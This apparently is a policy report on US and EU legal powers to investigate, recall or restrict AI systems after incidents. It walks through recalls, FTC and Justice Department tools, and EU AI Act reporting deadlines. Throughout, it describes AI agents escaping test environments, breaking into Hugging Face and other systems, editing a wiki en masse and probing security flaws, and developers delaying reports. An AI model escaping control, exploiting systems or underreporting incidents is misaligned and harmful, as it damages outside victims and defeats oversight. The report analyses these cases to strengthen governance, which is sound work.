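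On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between cones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and every affected car had new software by 29 June.

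Waymo's formal notice to NHTSA is dated 12 June, 62 days after the first of these events, though the company may have contacted the agency informally earlier. By then the cars had been off the freeways for more than three weeks. A company that owns its whole fleet can restrict it faster than any agency could, but it also judges for itself when a fix is good enough, and Waymo's April measures were clearly inadequate.

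Waymo acted faster in a case of flooding. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down but still drove into it. The same day, the company stopped its cars from using roads where similar flooding was likely. It decided on a recall four days later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected systems. The company was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

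Outside pressure came earlier in a case involving school buses. According to Michigan Public (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed a software recall that December, by which time it had already updated every affected vehicle.

### Medical devices and aircraft

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act on less proof than NHTSA needs. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company gets a hearing within ten days of the order, and the FDA can then turn the order into a recall. The FDA rarely has to use these powers, because manufacturers almost always recall dangerous devices themselves. Software counts as a device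 if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients, with some exceptions.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft immediately if it finds a safety emergency. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a crash in Ethiopia, because evidence linked that crash to an earlier one in Indonesia. Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The software was not AI, but airlines could not fix it themselves, just as a hospital could not fix a faulty AI model.

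The FAA certifies aircraft designs before they fly, and the FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. Like the California DMV, both can therefore reconsider a permission they have already given. But even with this power, regulators can act only as quickly as they get evidence, and the FAA's order came 135 days after the crash in Indonesia.

### One model in a car, a hospital and a bank

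Suppose that in early December 2026 a developer updates a general-purpose model, and the new version confuses units of measurement. A carmaker uses the model in an assistant that can set the cruise control, a software company uses it in a tool that calculates drug doses, and a bank uses it to process foreign payments. On the same day, a car asked to travel at 100 kilometres per hour accelerates to 100 miles per hour and crashes, a patient receives an overdose, and the bank pays a supplier in dollars instead of yen.

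| Product | Regulator | What it could do | Reach over the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car assistant | NHTSA | Press the carmaker for a recall, or eventually order one | Arguable, if the model counts as vehicle equipment |
| Dosing tool | FDA | Order the toolmaker to stop distribution and notify hospitals | Weak, unless the developer markets the model for medical use |
| Payment system | Federal bank regulators | Order the bank to stop using it | They can examine some companies that serve banks |

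Federal law lets NHTSA order recalls of vehicle equipment as well as whole vehicles, and since 2016 the agency has maintained that software can count as equipment. Cruise accepted this in practice by filing its 2023 recall as an *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). NHTSA also served its first crash-reporting order on 108 companies, including AI and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

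Cruise wrote its software to drive its own cars, but a developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses could argue that the carmaker chose to connect the model to the cruise control. Even if NHTSA won that argument, its recall would cover only the cars. A hospital tool or a bank's payment system built on the same model would keep running.

The developer could stop all three failures fastest. If the products use the model over the internet, the developer can restore the previous version for everyone, perhaps within minutes. If the carmaker stores its own copy in each vehicle, the carmaker has to send out an update itself. If the developer denied that its model was at fault, each regulator would have to press the company it supervises. A school or law firm using the same model might have no safety regulator.

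No US office could suspend the model the way the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, because a developer needs no federal permit to release one. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but these cover only foreigners' access. The FTC could investigate the developer across all three industries, though probably only after the damage was done. EU law does include powers over general-purpose models themselves.

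The regulators might also take days to realise that they were dealing with the same problem. The bank would have 36 hours to report a serious incident. The carmaker would have five days if the crash met NHTSA's criteria and the driver assistance was on, while a device maker ordinarily has 30 days to report a death or serious injury. None of these reports would necessarily include the name of the model. Each agency could require companies to give the model's name and version, and could pass them to CAISI. This would help officials find the right developer to call, though it would not give anyone a new power to stop the model.

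## Investigating and penalising a developer afterwards: the FTC and the Justice Department

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate an AI developer whatever industry uses its models, but it usually takes months to act and rarely has the power to fine a company for a first offence. Its quickest option, an emergency court order, could in principle stop a model within days. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, but the main US hacking law does not easily apply to a developer whose agent has done something unintended.

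### Orders for information

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer written questions about their business. The FTC does not have to allege that anyone broke the law, so it mostly uses these orders to study an industry. On 11 September 2025 it sent them to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to ask how they tested and monitored the effects of their companion chatbots on children.

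On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain their personalised pricing and gave them 45 days to answer, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. On the same schedule, the chatbot companies' answers would have arrived in late October 2025. A published report takes longer. The FTC questioned cloud companies and AI developers about their partnerships in January 2024, and its staff reported almost a year later.

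A 6(b) order is therefore too slow for an incident still under way. But the FTC could use one to make every leading developer describe its control incidents of the past year in the same format, which would partly make up for the lack of a federal duty to report them. A federal paperwork law requires White House clearance before an agency asks ten or more companies the same questions, but there are few enough leading developers for the FTC to stay under that limit.

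If FTC staff suspect a breach, they can use a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, so the company can delay complying for weeks or months.

The FTC Act also generally bars the FTC from sharing the material without the company's consent, except with Congress and other law enforcement agencies. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is not a law enforcement agency, so the FTC might learn how an agent escaped but be unable to show the evidence to CAISI's officials, who are best able to understand it.

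### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Suppose again that an agent strays from a hacking test and copies files from a furniture retailer's server. The FTC could argue that the developer engaged in an unfair practice by running a dangerous test in an environment with an open route to the internet. That argument would not require treating the agent as a wrongdoer.

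If the retailer lost only a few thousand dollars in staff time, the injury would probably be too small to count as substantial. If the files held the personal data of 200,000 customers, it probably would be, because the FTC can add up small harms to many people. Those customers could not have avoided the injury, since they had no way of knowing about the test. The developer could argue that hacking tests make everyone safer, but it could have gained the same benefit with the connection closed.

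The test is harder to meet when the victim is a government office. The visa applications that an Anthropic model filed wasted officials' time, but it is difficult to name a consumer they injured.

The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC does not have to wait for harm, so in theory it could act on a near-miss or even on the finding of a dangerous capability. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a narrower view, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. In 2024, before he became chairman, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the FTC was stretching the law by penalising the maker of a general-purpose tool for what others might do with it. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the settlement in late 2025. A developer accused over a capability that had not yet hurt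 anyone would cite his dissent.

Deception is often simpler to prove. The FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could enforce the commitments developers made in the White House Accord. Although the accord is voluntary, a company that falsely announced it had hired an outside auditor would be taking a real legal risk. A vague promise would be much harder to enforce.

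Ferguson has become tougher on developers since the Hugging Face break-in. On 25 September he said audit logs had shown the systems carrying out instructions, and he rejected talk of agents that "break loose", according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*. He also suggested the FTC could act against developers that conceal incidents, as it does against companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

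Three weeks later, NIST, the NSA and CISA based their guidance on agents' "uninstructed actions", which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's account. The disagreement matters little under Section 5, because the FTC does not have to prove that a developer intended the harm, but it matters much more in a criminal case.

### Injunctions, settlements and fines

If the FTC finds a breach, its commissioners can vote to bring a complaint before the agency's own administrative judge or in federal court. Section 13(b) allows a court to halt conduct when the FTC has reason to believe a company is breaking or about to break the law.

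For decades, courts also used section 13(b) to make companies give up money. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the section authorises injunctions but not repayment. The FTC can still seek refunds by another route, but for a general breach of Section 5 it must first win an administrative case. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would rarely be true of a careless test.

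A first breach of Section 5 usually brings no fine, because Congress authorised civil penalties mainly for violations of specific rules and existing FTC orders. Most cases therefore end in a consent order, in which the company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Breaking that order can cost just over $53,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

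A consent order can require a company to delete a model. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app, and the FTC accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The final order of May 2021 gave the company 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, but imposed no fine. The order came more than four years after Everalbum introduced the facial recognition feature in February 2017.

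Deletion made sense for Everalbum because the company had built its models from photos it should not have used. It would be harder to justify for a model that was trained lawfully and later broke into someone's server.

| FTC action | First public step | Result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of AI partnerships | Orders, January 2024 | Staff report, January 2025 | About 12 months |
| Everalbum | Proposed settlement, January 2021 | Final order to delete models, May 2021 | About 4 months |
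| Rytr | Proposed settlement, September 2024 | Final order, December 2024; cancelled a year later | About 3 months |
| Facebook's second case | Inquiry confirmed, March 2018 | $5 billion settlement, July 2019 | 16 months |

The times for Everalbum and Rytr leave out the investigations, which the FTC carried out in private before it announced the settlements.

### How quickly a court could stop a model

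A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or so, without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent enough. In June 2009 the FTC asked a California court to shut down 3FN, an internet provider it accused of hosting spam networks and other criminal services. Within days, the court ordered the data centres and network companies that served 3FN to disconnect it.

The FTC investigated 3FN before it went to court, and in an AI emergency the investigation would cause most of the delay. Staff would need sworn evidence of what the model was doing, and most of it would be on the developer's servers. The commissioners would then have to authorise the lawsuit, which could take only hours, since just two of them voted on the October pricing orders. The FTC could probably get an order in two or three days if it already had the logs and an expert witness, but several weeks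 would be more realistic if it had to start from a news report.

By then the developer would usually have stopped the agent, which also creates a legal difficulty. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the alleged misconduct had ended years earlier and the FTC had not shown that more was about to happen. A developer could make the same argument the day after it shut down a test. The FTC's answer would be stronger if the developer had already let several agents escape.

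A court injunction could in principle stop a developer from using a model inside its own laboratory, even if no foreigners had access to it. The export controls that the Commerce Department used in June depended on foreigners having access. To get an injunction, the FTC would still have to show a likely injury to consumers, and as far as is publicly known, it has never sought one over a frontier model.

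### The inquiry into AI developers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. It had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* in The Indian Express. In 2023 the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about the company's security practices and use of personal data, but that inquiry is not known to have led to a case.

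The new inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation, as Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). The FTC has little power to penalise non-profits, so it probably wants mainly evidence from METR. Even so, other evaluators may hesitate to enter a developer's offices if they expect a subpoena afterwards.

On 14 October, 93 days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing documents could support a deception case if a company's safety claims did not match its internal records.

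On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The same day, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public and warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. An investigation can therefore put pressure on a company long before any judgment.

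As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced a case against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

### Ferguson's two jobs

Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that wants developers to report incidents freely. On 14 October, five days after the task force's statement, his agency demanded incident records from two developers. The task force began work on a reporting process the next day.

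A developer's frank report to the task force may reach Ferguson, whose agency, the FTC, could sue the company. The FTC Act limits his ability to share subpoenaed documents with his task force colleagues, but it is unclear what would stop the task force's information from reaching the FTC. The task force's November advice on liability most likely protects only the victims of attacks.

Developers also have reason to doubt that the FTC chair sympathises with them. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* (Koenig, 2026). Anthropic predicted in its share filing that it would continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

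The arrangement lets Ferguson tell the task force what existing law allows, and companies may report more readily to someone who could punish them for silence. But those benefits don't require the same person to receive the reports and decide whether to sue. If Ferguson stepped aside from the AI cases, a single remaining commissioner could be left to decide them, which would not be ideal either.

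Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally cannot use them to punish the people who file them. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. CAISI could collect reports of AI near-misses on the same terms, while the FTC kept its power to investigate break-ins that harmed outsiders.

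### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*, two senior officials lead it, and its members come from the FBI and the department's main legal divisions. The task force must organise criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep investigations from interfering with one another, recommend priorities and act as the department's contact with the White House task force. It will also write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's safeguards.

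When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle. According to National Law Review, this is likely to slow investigations somewhat and give defence lawyers another place to argue their case. Under the memorandum, notification should not cause delay. Prosecutors may skip it when there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. An escaped agent would probably meet both conditions.

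The FTC is not on the published list of members. FTC and criminal investigators could therefore seek the same logs and witnesses from one developer. The White House task force would be the most obvious link between them. The FTC and the Justice Department can share evidence under the FTC Act. The FTC would also have to contact the Justice Department before seeking most fines, because it must normally give the department 45 days to bring the penalty case.

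The memorandum is mainly about foreign states, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI. A developer that loses control of an agent is harder to prosecute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The developer's conduct after the incident might be easier to prosecute. Cruise's criminal fine was for a false report about the crash, and a developer that lied to federal investigators would risk a similar penalty.

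### Whether existing liability law is enough

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing law applies to AI companies. In *Slippery slop*, she points out that product liability law covers defective goods, that companies can be liable for negligence, and that several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies proceed past the first stage. She has also said that releasing AI agents without adequate means to detect and stop rogue behaviour can violate the FTC Act, according to The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*.

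Ferguson agrees that regulators should use existing law first and consider new powers only if it proves inadequate. Even the chief executive of Hugging Face thinks current cyber law is probably sufficient, as Bolt reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026).

This view is attractive because liability applies even to harms nobody predicted. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to close the network connection before the test, and it knows more about its own systems than any regulator does. Congress does not have to specify every precaution in advance.

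But the threat of liability deters developers only if they find it credible. The same laws applied throughout 2026 and did not prevent the break-ins. A victim may never learn which company's agent was responsible, the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay.

A lawsuit cannot contain an agent that has already escaped. The Hugging Face break-in lasted three days, and even a fast injunction might have arrived after it was over. Supporters of existing law could reply that fear of liability makes developers respond faster. That may be true when developers have noticed the incident, but the same fear can also make them slower to tell anyone else.

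Khan supports liability but also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems and independent supervision. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called again for tighter rules on 30 November, citing their own decisions to pause tests and releases. Ferguson may be right to suspect their motives, but the weakness they describe is real, because in each of those pauses the company decided for itself when to stop.

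## Reporting a serious incident to the EU AI Office

In the European Union, the developer of a very capable AI model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The EU AI Act requires the report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code that sets deadlines of two to 15 days. OpenAI had formally reported at least one incident by September 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to report covers a model that escapes from an internal test. It probably doesn't if the escape harms nobody.

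### Who must report, and what

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

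Indirect harm counts, so an agent that shuts down a warehouse could cause a serious incident at a hospital that runs out of supplies.

Article 55 applies to developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A developer based outside the EU has the same duty if it offers its model there. The experts who led the drafting of the voluntary code's safety rules assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the rules, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

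This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that these providers report to the national market surveillance authority, not to the AI Office. Providers ordinarily have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority must then notify the Commission.

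The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but not the AI Office's new powers (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 can have very little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lawyer might still argue that it already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements.

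The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, with examples of serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft does not cover Article 55. A developer of a frontier model therefore has less official guidance on which incidents count as serious than a company that makes recruitment software.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

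| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, theft of weights, or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, however long ago the incident happened. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. For the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's five days would most naturally run from 20 July, when it found the link to its agents.

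Developers have twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, possibly because it takes longer to establish whether a chatbot's advice contributed to someone's death, while a cyberattack may still be spreading. The deadlines are outer limits, and a developer that knows the facts on the first day would have trouble arguing that waiting until the tenth was not an undue delay.

The first report must identify the model, the victims, the harm and the chain of events, and explain what the developer has done. It must also include any action the developer recommends to the authorities, which could be the most useful part in an emergency. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission does not treat a report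 as an admission of wrongdoing.

Signatories also promise to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and research papers, and to tell outsiders how to report one. A researcher who finds traces of an escaped AI agent should therefore be able to find out how to report them.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies may have joined or left since then.

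Article 55 of the AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signed the Code of Practice. Meta, which did not sign, must still report serious incidents without undue delay and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying, but it has no fixed deadline. The AI Office could reasonably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark for Meta too. Because the Code is voluntary, a signatory that misses a deadline has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to explain why its delay was not undue. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act.

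### Cybersecurity notices to other offices

A single event can require reports under several EU laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman points out. Two cybersecurity laws have much shorter deadlines than the Code.

The NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services, as well as some smaller ones. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. These go to the national cybersecurity authority or computer emergency team, depending on the country, and their exact form also varies. The directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by October 2024. Most missed that date, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states.

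The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements follow on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security. The same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply. The notices go to a national emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

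This law is hard to apply to an AI agent. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" used it without the system owner's permission. If the agent had simply got out of a badly isolated test, the manufacturer could argue that nobody malicious was involved. Relying on that argument in the first 24 hours would be risky, because the manufacturer probably wouldn't yet know who or what was behind the attack.

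### An example: an agent disables a hospital supplier

Suppose a company makes dialysis filters and delivers them to hospitals through subsidiaries in Germany and Belgium. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December 2026, an AI agent breaks in through a flaw in the company's remote-access software and disables its ordering systems in both countries. The company notices at once and tells the software's manufacturer that morning. The agent runs on a model with systemic risk that is already on sale in Europe. The model's developer, which has signed the Code, learns on 9 December that the model was involved.

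| Latest date | Who reports | Recipient | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | Supplier | German and Belgian cybersecurity authorities | NIS2 early warning |
| 9 December | Software manufacturer | National emergency team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act early warning |
| 11 December | Supplier | German and Belgian cybersecurity authorities | NIS2 notification |
| 11 December | Supplier | Data protection authorities | Data-breach notice, if personal data is at risk |
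| 11 December | Software manufacturer | National emergency team and ENISA | Cyber Resilience Act notification |
| 11 December | Developer | AI Office | First report, if the attack counts as disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 14 December | Developer | AI Office | First report, if it counts only as a cybersecurity breach |
| 30 December | Software manufacturer | National emergency team and ENISA | Final report, if a fix is ready on 16 December |
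| 8 January 2027 | Developer | AI Office | Update, four weeks after a first report on 11 December |
| 11 January 2027 | Supplier | German and Belgian cybersecurity authorities | NIS2 final report |
| 16 March 2027 | Developer | AI Office | Final report, if it resolves the incident on 15 January |

The deadline is either 11 or 14 December, depending on whether the disruption was irreversible. It probably was not if the supplier restored its systems from backups within a week, though patients who missed dialysis might have suffered irreversible harm. The developer would be wise to file by 11 December, since the Code allows an incomplete first report. It may also have to send copies to German and Belgian authorities. If a patient died because of the shortage, the developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved.

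The German and Belgian authorities would hear about the attack up to five days before the AI Office did. But the early warnings they received would come from a supplier that might not know an AI agent was responsible. If the developer did not discover its model's involvement until January, its deadline would also move to January. Nobody would have to file a report under Article 73, because its high-risk category is not yet in use.

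### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv. OpenAI informed the Commission before its 21 July announcement, so officials must have heard within about a day of the company finding the link. The date of the formal report is not public, and OpenAI may have filed it after that first notice.

It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report on its three break-ins. An official quoted by The Indian Express described the early notices Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commission as bilateral contact and expected more information from both.

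Accounts conflict about an incident on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. According to research described in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), about 3,100 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits there between 11 May and 2 July. The agents stored results, passed links and answers to one another, and in some cases tried to exploit the site's security flaws. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September.

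Two days later, the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not say when. ABC Color and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took him to mean a report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. In his published remarks, Regnier did not specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the one involving Hugging Face. If OpenAI did report the wiki incident, the report may well have been late, because Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

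OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident by 18 September. It said that its agents had used the software repository for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly, which is plausible if the company reported only its most serious incident. That week OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

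In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Neither company is publicly known to have reported one to the AI Office. The Office keeps reports confidential, so it may have received reports that are not publicly known.

### A model still in testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting duty. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover such cases, according to MLex (2026).

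A Commission official takes a broader view of the Act. The official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this interpretation could set off the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

The text of the Act partly supports both sides. It defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident. But an agent that breaks into another company is no longer doing the testing that its developer planned. Recital 115, which explains the duty in Article 55, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", which would make little sense if development before release could never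 lead to a reportable incident. Recitals help judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

The Hugging Face break-in is probably reportable, although OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was one it had never released, according to The Next Web. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business group, noted that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, even if the developer keeps testing it. The next escape may involve only unreleased models, and Herbosch likewise warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

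Signatories have less room to rely on the exemption because they promised to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would break that promise if they didn't report a model's escape from a test, but Meta never made it.

The Commission's interpretation is more sensible, because the victim of a break-in is harmed just as much if the model was unreleased. But the official's test of whether a model affects the EU market does not appear in Article 2(8), and a court might not accept it. An amendment could settle the question by ending the exemption whenever a model acts outside its test environment.

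### An incident without harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it leads to one of four listed outcomes, so a model's misbehaviour alone does not qualify. The agents on DseWiki took over someone else's website for weeks, but nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web points out that such an incident has no obvious reporting deadline.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories need to include data on near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems connected to those near misses. A company therefore does not have to report an isolated near miss, as is usually the case in the United States.

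Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but these are not among the Act's four outcomes. A signatory could point out that the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's and argue that a break-in without serious consequences is not a serious incident. The AI Office would probably reject that argument because it would leave the five-day category with very little to cover. If the agent copied personal data, the developer might have to report on a different ground, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

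The incident in which an agent entered the furniture retailer's server during a test would be a borderline case. The retailer lost a few thousand dollars, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies how large a breach must be to count as serious.

The difference between signatories and other developers matters most when a model's weights are stolen. A signatory has five days to report the theft, even if nobody has yet used the copy. A developer that has not signed could argue that it need not report, because the theft has not harmed anyone's health, infrastructure or rights, and copying a file does not seriously damage property. The AI Office might then learn of the theft only after someone had used the stolen model.

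Discovering that a model has a dangerous capability does not count as an incident under either text. Signatories report a model's risks to the AI Office around the time they release the model. If a test in December showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer planned to release the model in March, the Office might not hear about the result for three months.

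## Restricting or withdrawing a model in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and to fine a developer that refuses. Procedural rules in force since 10 August also let the Commission order a model off the EU market in an emergency, before it finishes investigating. As far as is publicly known, by mid-October it had used only the mildest of its formal powers, requesting information. None of these powers clearly covers a model that its developer runs in the United States and has never offered in Europe.

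### From an alert to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, and it does so through the AI Office. The Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, it can use the following formal powers:

| Step | Condition | Who decides | Company's right to be heard | Time limit |
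|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Suspicion of a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Majority of the scientific panel | None at this stage | AI Office responds within two weeks |
| Request for documents (Article 91) | Information needed to check compliance | Commission | Optional talks beforehand | Set in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Documents are insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | AI Office, after consulting member states | Optional talks; objections to outside experts | Set in each request for access |
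| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | Normally ten working days; afterwards if urgent | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intentional or negligent breach, or refusal of a request | Commission | At least 21 days to reply in writing | Five years from the breach, with extensions |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The panel's rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), require a simple majority of its members, or 31 experts, to support the alert. The Office's two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.

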